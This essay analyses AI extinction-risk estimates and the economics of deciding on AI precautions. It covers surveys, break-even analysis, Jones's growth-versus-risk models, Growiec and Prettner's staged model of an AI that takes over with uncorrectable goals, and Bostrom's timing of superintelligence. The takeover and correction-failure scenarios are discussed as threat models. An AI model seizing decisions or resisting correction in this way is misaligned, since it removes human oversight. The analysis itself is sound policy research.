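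AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and papers from 2026 continue to use the 2023 figures as their benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median expert expects AI's effects by 2040 to match those of a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The panel's first results were easy to misread. The Institute initially presented 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but panelists had predicted what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to events. Someone certain that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of colleagues to pick the rapid scenario. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected its wording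 after criticism.

The estimates from 2026 are mostly higher, but they come from weaker sources. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the survey's main question, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who attend such an event are not a random sample. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models the same question. Models learn from human writing, so their 10% estimate adds little independent evidence.

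In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). He gave the estimate after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so their average would mean very little.

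Surveys of researchers' attitudes also conflict. Writing for a University College London team that questioned more than 4,000 researchers, Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

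### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write *AI Snake Oil*, argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of AI-caused extinction. There is no reference class, or set of similar past cases, from which to estimate how often it happens. The available analogies also conflict, since humans have driven many less capable species extinct but no earlier technology has wiped out humanity.

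Some unprecedented events are predictable because scientists agree on a model. For example, astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the odds that it will hit the Earth. No accepted model connects today's AI systems to human extinction. Even Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who takes the danger very seriously, writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody has quantitative models of future scientific advances together with the social and political changes around them.

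That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust when the person has often been right before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. The group's median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This is a reason to trust their forecasts of the pace of progress, but predicting a test score a year ahead is very different from predicting whether humanity will survive. Small probabilities are also hard to check, because we would need hundreds of comparable questions with known answers to tell whether a forecaster who said 1% should have said 0.01%.

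Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim unsupported by data. The philosopher Jon Elster made a similar point about political forecasts. He thought one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on the answer.

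### Deciding without an estimate

People must decide what to do about a risk even if they decline to estimate it. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) compares policymakers to a pedestrian at a crosswalk, who can refuse a bet but must either cross or wait. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the danger is small enough or the available precautions are poor enough.

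The Dutch book argument is a more formal version of this point. Suppose you would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells you both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever the weather. To avoid such losses, your betting odds must obey the laws of probability, and an observer can infer your probabilities from those odds. Phillips-Robins argues that a policymaker can't escape this requirement by refusing to bet, since every policy is a bet that its benefits will exceed its costs.

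The argument that every policy implies some probability proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. A government that rejects a safety programme is acting as if the programme would reduce the risk by less than some amount, but this doesn't show whether it thinks the danger is remote or the programme is useless. The argument also doesn't show that 5% is the right probability. It does rule out the common inference from "nobody knows the probability" to "we can act as if it were zero". Critics of the estimates can accept that and favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, such as better computer security.

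Grace defends a modest use for the survey, which is to show that some people who work on AI worry about extinction. It can show this even if the researchers' numbers are poor forecasts. People used to say that nobody in the field had this worry, which would have been a strong reason for reassurance if true.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that if there is any chance that God exists, we should bet on it, because the possible reward is infinite. Some critics think warnings about AI work the same way, by treating extinction as so great a loss that its probability no longer matters. Phillips-Robins describes a case that does have this form. Some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a structure of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, even that tiny chance would justify banning accelerators.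 Anyone could then block any project by suggesting that it might end the world, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

Whether the comparison is fair depends greatly on the size of the probability. At $10 million per statistical life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is therefore worth $3.4 million, which would barely pay for a small research programme. So small a chance can dominate policy only if we count people who don't exist yet. With 10 quadrillion possible future people, equally valued, eliminating it is worth $100 trillion. Eliminating a 5% chance is worth $170 trillion without counting any future people, and even eliminating the superforecasters' 0.38% chance is worth about $13 trillion.

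Bengio rejects the comparison, since 5% isn't a tiny probability and the argument for caution doesn't need infinite losses. He is right about any argument that starts from a chance of a few percent and counts people alive today. The comparison does apply to Jonas's ban on risking extermination, however small the risk, and to the claim that, because trillions of people might live in the future, a project deserves funding even if it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction.

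Some arguments fall between the two. A single law or research grant might reduce a 5% risk only very slightly, so its expected benefit also depends on a tiny probability. But many such contributions can add up to a large reduction in a danger that is quite likely to be real. Many precautions against strangelets, by contrast, would still save no one if strangelets can't destroy the Earth.

Ignoring every tiny probability isn't satisfactory either. If you could save one life for certain, you would give that up for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. You would probably then trade that for a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, and so on. After enough trades, you would almost certainly save nobody, and if you object to that result, you have to say which trade was the mistake. Phillips-Robins doesn't identify one, but thinks officials can usually avoid the problem because extravagant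 promises deserve less belief. If credibility falls faster than the promised benefit grows, a bigger promise has a lower expected value.

### Break-even analysis

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is high enough for a precaution to pay for itself. Break-even analysis calculates how high that is. If a measure costs C, extinction would kill N people and the value of a statistical life is V, the measure pays for itself when it lowers the probability of extinction by at least

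C / (N × V)

A measure that costs 1% of US GDP costs about $290 billion. If 340 million American lives are valued at $3,400 trillion, dividing the cost by that value shows that the measure must lower the risk of all Americans dying by at least 0.0085 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 12,000. This is equivalent to saving 29,000 American lives on average. The required reduction is the same whatever the initial risk, so the measure must remove a larger share of the risk when the initial risk is smaller.

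| Initial chance of extinction | Share of it that the measure must remove |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 0.17% |
| 0.38% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 85% |
| 0.001% | Cannot break even |

People who accept either the superforecasters' figure or the AI researchers' could support the measure if they think it would remove a twentieth of the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 should reject it even if it would remove the danger completely.

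Americans could never pay the $3,400 trillion, which is more than 100 times US GDP, but the calculation assumes only that each of them would pay about $850 to avoid a 1-in-12,000 chance of dying. That is closer to the small trades from which economists derive the value of a statistical life.

The example leaves out people outside the United States, future generations, and catastrophes short of extinction. Counting them would make the measure easier to justify. Counting other omitted factors would make it harder to justify. If the measure cost $290 billion a year for ten years, it would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 1,200, ignoring discounting. A pause would also delay new medicines, and every 29,000 Americans who died as a result would add another 1 in 12,000 to the required reduction. If the measure could also increase the risk, for instance by letting less careful developers take the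 lead, only the net reduction counts.

A more basic difficulty is that the published estimates give the size of the risk, while break-even analysis depends on how much a measure would change it. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may disagree completely about whether a pause would lower it. The method is still useful because it narrows their dispute to whether the pause would reduce the risk by a stated amount.

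### Catastrophe in official cost-benefit analysis

US agencies follow a White House document called Circular A-4 when they weigh the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation. When Phillips-Robins wrote for the Institute for Law & AI in 2022, no one had tried to value the regulation of hostile or misaligned AI in a public regulatory assessment. The Supreme Court had allowed agencies to treat some small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

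Phillips-Robins proposed amending the circular to make agencies quantify catastrophic risks, meaning threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and state how uncertain their estimates were. Agencies would also have to explain in words why the policy made sense. Phillips-Robins also proposed non-binding principles under which agencies would not dismiss a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. The third proposal was an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates and planned responses.

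Phillips-Robins decided against basing the amendment on the precautionary principle, partly because regulators following maximin would reject a life-saving heart drug over a 0.001% chance of serious long-term harm to millions of patients. Regulators could limit precaution to threats above some level of plausibility, but they would need probabilities to set that level, and could then use those probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis.

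The written explanation is meant to catch faulty calculations. When a result depends on a tiny chance of a huge loss, a small change in either number can reverse it, so Phillips-Robins wants officials to have a plausible case that doesn't rest on the arithmetic alone. The proposal would also make an agency's implicit probabilities public, so critics could challenge them. It wouldn't make those probabilities more accurate, and an agency could still influence the result through its choice of experts. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the existential risk specialists' median estimate was more than 12 times the superforecasters'.

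### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this weak, the outcome can depend on who has to provide more. Bengio puts the burden of proof on people who say there is nothing to worry about. He wants very strong evidence before anyone dismisses the danger, because the stakes are extreme and nobody yet knows how to make an AI smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want the government to restrict people's freedom.

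These positions are partly compatible. A person can believe both that no one has shown AI to be safe and that no one has shown a ban to be justified. Bengio's argument gives good reason to study the danger and prepare for it, but supporters of a particular restriction also need evidence that it would help. The freedom objection is much stronger against a ban than against a requirement to report accidents.

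Break-even analysis suggests that the burden of proof should rise with the cost of the measure. On the same assumptions as before, a $290 million testing programme has to cut the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 12 million, while a pause that costs 10% of GDP has to cut it by about 1 in 1,200. Supporters of the pause therefore have to argue for an effect 10,000 times as large. Supporters of the testing programme need direct evidence that the tests find dangerous systems and that developers act on the results, because supporters of almost any proposal can claim a reduction as small as 1 in 12 million, and no survey or forecast could detect it.

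## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

A precaution that costs 10% of GDP leaves people about a tenth poorer, but giving up advanced AI might cost them far more. At 2% growth a year, incomes slightly more than double in 40 years, while at 10% they rise about 55-fold. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024; working paper 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers how much extinction risk would be worth taking for such growth. He tries to find out which quantities matter most to the answer. He doesn't try to settle whether anyone should shut AI down, because nobody can measure those quantities precisely.

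### When to switch the AI off

Suppose a planner acting for all of humanity can run an advanced AI for as long as seems worthwhile. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year carries a chance δ of human extinction. Growth and risk both stop once the planner switches the AI off. After T years, consumption has risen from c<sub>0</sub> to c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>, and the chance that humanity has survived is e<sup>−δT</sup>. Jones simplifies further by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so survivors consume the higher amount forever.

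Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. The planner picks the T that maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the survivors' utility:

e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>)

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they don't affect the best T. Running the AI a moment longer adds utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar, and loses utility at the rate δ × u(c). The planner should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

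u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts a year's utility into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses that amount as a multiple of annual consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

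If g is 10% and δ is 1%, another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of losing their lives. With a year of life worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, so the planner should continue. If growth raises the value of a year of life to ten years of consumption, the expected loss reaches 10% and cancels the gain, so the planner stops. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the outset, so the planner never starts.

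The value of a year of life rises with wealth because extra dollars matter less to richer people, while a year of life includes everything they enjoy in it. They will therefore give up more dollars to keep it. How fast the value rises depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ. When someone's consumption doubles, the utility of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. Jones uses a standard utility function,

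u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1,

and sets the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. The results for a 1% yearly risk are below, with c measured as a multiple of today's consumption.

| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
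| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c<sup>2</sup> − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before it reaches ten, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for that growth. When γ is 2, the value of life reaches ten after consumption rises by 57%.

The 1% and 2% risks, which Jones calls "completely made up", fall on either side of the limit above which AI is not worth running. Since a year of life starts out worth six years of consumption, AI with 10% growth is worth running only if the yearly risk is below a sixth of 10%, or about 1.7%, whatever the value of γ. Forecasters whose risk estimates differ by a factor of two could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything else. Jones also suspects that an AI clever enough to transform the economy is the kind most likely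 to be dangerous, so an optimist can't freely assume both high growth and low risk.

The acceptable risk also depends on income. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and would refuse even a 1% risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, Jones suggests that poorer countries might be more willing to gamble on AI than the United States.

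### A single gamble

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk, which humanity faces at the moment it adopts AI. Survivors then enjoy faster growth permanently. This removes the need to guess the risk, because the model yields the highest one worth taking. If U<sub>0</sub> is total welfare without AI and U<sub>AI</sub> is welfare with AI when humanity survives, the planner should adopt AI as long as the risk is below

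1 − U<sub>0</sub>/U<sub>AI</sub>

Welfare here is the utility of everyone alive in each year, added up over time and discounted. Jones assumes that without AI consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The discount rate minus the birth rate is 1%. Adding the death rate gives a net rate r of 2%, at which the planner in effect discounts each person's future utility. With γ at 2, and leaving out the population size, welfare works out as

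7/r − 1/(r + g)

Without AI this is 350 − 25, or 325. With 10% growth it is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The planner should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, which is 4.9%. The table gives the limits for other cases. (Jones uses 1.01 in place of 1 because the formula requires γ to be above 1.)

| What AI brings if humanity survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
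| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, so infinite consumption adds little. In the example with γ at 2, a person's utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth can improve a year of life by more than a sixth. Growth of 10% brings people close to the ceiling within a few decades. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and regards it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

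Longer lives avoid the ceiling because they add years instead of improving each one. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years and lowers the net rate r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the first term of the formula from 350 to 467. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both concern whether people are alive, so lower mortality can directly offset a higher risk of extinction. Longer lives are also central to Nick Bostrom's later model of when to launch advanced AI.

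The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below every limit in the table. The AI researchers' median of 5% is just above the limit for fast growth at γ = 2, so a planner who believed it would narrowly refuse. But a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.99% would reverse that decision. A planner who believed a higher estimate, such as 50%, would refuse AI at γ = 2 even with infinite consumption and doubled lifespans. The comparison is rough, partly because some of the estimates allowed for the chance that nobody builds such an AI.

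Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, keeping γ at 2 and consumption infinite. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would forfeit more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Adding the death rate gives a net discount rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts for about 11 times as much.

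This 91% depends heavily on the assumption that birth rates never change, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. Jones also models a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, where doubling lifespans doubles the population and the planner accepts up to a 50% risk. Both figures depend on counting a larger population as proportionally better. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), an online commentary on the paper, Tom Houlden points out that a planner who maximises expected welfare in this way should accept a coin toss between extinction and slightly more than double the welfare, and keep accepting such bets until humanity is almost certainly extinct.

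Houlden cites an objection by the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise the ceiling on utility. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics or a telephone. In the example with γ at 2, if AI immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 10, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to about 34%, even if no one lived longer. Economists estimate γ from the choices of people living with today's products, and they can learn little from those choices about how good life could become with products that don't exist yet.

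### One planner and everyone's deaths

Jones's models have a single planner decide how much risk to take, but no single planner controls AI. In remarks quoted in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman raised the same objection to an earlier model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which he said treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision for all of humanity. A developer who launches a dangerous system can keep much of the profit while billions of other people bear most of the risk, so developers may go well past the point where the planner would stop. Jones adds that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The models' limits on acceptable risk are therefore more useful for judging developers' decisions than for predicting them.

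The planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. One reason to consider it worse is that survivors of a partial loss can have children and rebuild. In Jones's model, though, they never make up the loss, because births are a fixed share of the population, so 10% fewer people today means 10% fewer at every later date.

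The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. This could make them willing to sacrifice more to prevent extinction than to avoid an equal risk to themselves. But Growiec and Prettner find that people who expect extinction also become more impatient, which reduces their incentive to prevent it. A planner who copied people's actual impatience might therefore do too little to prevent extinction.

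### What happens without AI

In the stopping model, switching AI off ends economic growth. This makes AI look better than it should, because the economy would probably keep growing. Houlden lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. With 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, a planner with a γ of 1.01 runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and a planner with a γ of 2 or 3 never starts. AI is less attractive here because it adds only eight percentage points of growth, some of which would have come later anyway, and because extinction would destroy a future that would have grown richer without AI.

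The gains in life expectancy need a similar correction. Jones's second model includes 2% growth without AI, but it keeps the death rate at 1%. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate just as quickly, the limit for γ = 2 would fall from 29% to 4.3%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on how much longer people would live with advanced AI than without it. Specialised medical systems that posed no extinction risk would weaken that case.

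Neither of Jones's models lets the planner make AI safer before using it. Jones concedes that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced, and he studied spending on safety in a separate 2025 paper. Houlden examined a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raised welfare only when γ was close to 1 and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. The largest gain was 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, and some other cases produced losses of about 0.4%.

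The planner who is least averse to risk gains most from a pause because that planner intends to run AI for many years and benefits from the lower risk in each of them. A more risk-averse planner (one with a higher γ) would run AI only briefly, so a small improvement in safety helps little, and the half-year delay still has a downside.

Houlden also asked how long a pause should last if each year of waiting cut the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. The original results favored a pause for some planners with γ near 1 but not for those with high γ. In one case, a five-year pause lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and in another, a 13-year pause lowered it to 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had picked the best of a group of similar options and missed better ones outside it. The corrected version favors pausing in more cases, apparently those with γ at 2 and 3.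 This makes sense because a short pause can lower welfare even when a long one would raise it. After 20 or 30 years of steady safety progress the risk is nearly gone, and waiting that long does little harm to planners who gain little from extra consumption.

The correction removes an apparently strong argument against long pauses, but it doesn't show that a pause would work. Houlden assumed a rate of safety progress and warned that pausing is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research. If researchers need access to more capable systems to learn how to control them, safety progress might slow as soon as development stops.

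Jones also assumes that a world without AI has no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) dispute this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, halting development means living with them indefinitely. Further development could produce safer technologies sooner and make people rich enough to spend more on protection. They conclude that some technological growth usually minimises total risk, and that the best rate may be high. They distinguish this continuing danger from the risk of developing new technologies, which permanent stagnation could avoid. Faster development raises this second kind of risk if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the yearly danger.

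Jones's limits can rise noticeably if AI reduces other extinction risks, even when those risks are small. For example, if γ is 2 and AI would halve an existing 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the acceptable one-time risk from AI with 10% growth rises from about 5% to about 7%. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner doubt that such benefits could outweigh the danger. They note that AI might also make other catastrophes more likely, for example by designing pathogens. They argue that humanity would probably survive natural hazards alone for at least a few hundred thousand years, whereas an AI without guaranteed alignment could cut humanity's expected future to decades.

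### Much stricter limits

Growiec and Prettner's own model, revised in April 2026, concerns an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect explosive growth only if the AI also takes over the main decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. They estimate growth at 1.75% a year without a takeover and 30% with one.

They divide the route to catastrophe into stages. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the chance that such an AI arrives, p<sub>2</sub> the chance that it then takes over, and p<sub>3</sub> the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. Even if its goals are good at first, they may turn out to be harmful later, and p<sub>4</sub> is the chance that nobody can correct them. The overall probability of doom is

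p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives an extinction risk of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate stages, so they calculate how much risk a planner should tolerate rather than forecast the risk. With γ at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner should tolerate at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28%.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. If the risk kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never accept it.

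The limit for immediate extinction rises to 45% at γ = 1 and falls to about 0.001% at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner think most of the evidence supports a γ above 1, but they include lower values because a few unusually risk-tolerant political leaders or company heads may decide for everyone. They also warn that γ serves several purposes at once. It describes how individuals spread their consumption over time, and economists have little evidence that it also describes how much existential risk humanity should accept.

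Most of the gap between the 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from the different values placed on life. Jones chose the utility function to match what Americans appear willing to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner's function gives life zero value at a consumption level of 1, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 on that scale. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million per year of life, compared with Jones's $250,000. If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but use Jones's value of six years of consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Someone could defend placing a higher value on preventing extinction than on preventing separate deaths, but would need a better reason than the model's units of consumption.

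Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what a planner would give up for safety are less sensitive to this choice. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers that to about 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, so people would regain today's standard of living in about seven years. To eliminate a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would still give up about a quarter of consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but their estimates are for eliminating the risk completely, which nobody yet knows how to do.

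## The lives lost to delay and the best time to build

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, millions of people it could have saved would die during each year of delay to make it safer. Amodei wants developers to slow down, but he feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. Jones's models leave out this trade-off between safety and the lives lost to delay.

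The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for warning about existential risk, tries to work out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) how long a delay would be worth the lives lost during it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that people must learn to give it human-friendly motives before they create it. He still treats extinction as a serious possibility in the 2026 paper, but he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, rather than an impersonal view, which also counts possible future people.

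### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Without it, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with the danger rising daily. The patient might sensibly delay the operation if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, but not for so long that the disease kills first.

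The comparison depends on the claim that the status quo is also fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. wolajacy repeats this line in arguing against a pause.

The first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate for ever would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

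(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today. Jones also found that longer lives can justify much more risk than higher incomes can.

Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't offer 97% as an acceptable risk. It is only the risk at which a launch stops raising average life expectancy, in a model that ignores who gets the extra years and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. The model also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later when the risk is lower.

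### When waiting stops paying

Suppose that a fraction m of people die each year before the launch, that a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and that safety work reduces p at a yearly rate r. People who die while waiting lose the 1 − p chance they had of surviving a launch, so waiting costs m(1 − p) a year. In return, the risk falls by rp a year. Waiting therefore pays as long as

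rp > m(1 − p), or equivalently p > m/(m + r)

Delaying advanced AI is worthwhile as long as safety work improves the odds of a good launch faster than ordinary deaths reduce the number of people who would benefit from one.

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives a risk of 50%. Suppose the risk starts there and falls at a rate of 20% a year, while 2.5% of people die each year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. At first, waiting lowers the risk by 10 percentage points a year and loses only 1.25 points to deaths, so it is clearly worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the loss when the risk reaches 0.025/0.225, or 11%. Since the risk after t years is 50% × e<sup>−0.2t</sup>, that takes about seven and a half years.

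| Wait in years | Still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 27% | 67% |
| 7.5 | 83% | 11% | 74% |
| 15 | 69% | 2.5% | 67% |
| 30 | 47% | 0.1% | 47% |

For the average living person, waiting 30 years is slightly worse than launching immediately with even odds of extinction, although the wait almost eliminates that risk.

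Bostrom's full formula also counts the years that people enjoy while they wait. If m<sub>0</sub> is the death rate before the launch and m<sub>1</sub> the rate after it, the time to launch is when

p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r)

He measures safety progress by the share of the risk that is eliminated each year. If the risk falls by exactly 20% a year (r = 0.223), slightly faster than in the example above, the formula gives a launch after 7.3 years at a risk of 9.8%. Most of the optimal delays in his table are also under ten years. The results for other rates of progress, again starting from a 50% risk, are below.

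| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait in years | Risk at launch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 | 9.8% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.0% |

The longest waits come when safety progress is moderately fast. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The result in the top row is hard to accept. If researchers can barely make superintelligence safer, the person-affecting calculation favours launching it at once, with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

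The assumed death rate also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. The 2.5% annual rate comes from giving everyone the same constant chance of dying, but deaths cluster at older ages. The 170,000 daily deaths amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the worked example gives a wait of about 13 years and a launch risk below 4%. The death rate among people alive today would rise somewhat as they aged, but the best wait would still be well over seven and a half years.

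### Discounting, better lives and the worst-off

Bostrom next supposes that people care less about years further in the future. If the quality of life does not change, this favours waiting, because the centuries a successful launch would add lose most of their value, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight. The effect is small at a 3% discount rate. In the example where risk falls by 20% a year, the best wait lengthens from 7.3 years to 7.8.

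If life after the launch is also better, discounting has the opposite effect and favors launching sooner, because impatient people dislike postponing the improvement. If life becomes twice as good, the best wait at a 3% discount rate falls to 5.6 years, with a launch risk of 14%. Further improvements shorten the wait by less and less. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people should still wait about four years, because a better life after the launch also gives them more reason to make the launch safer.

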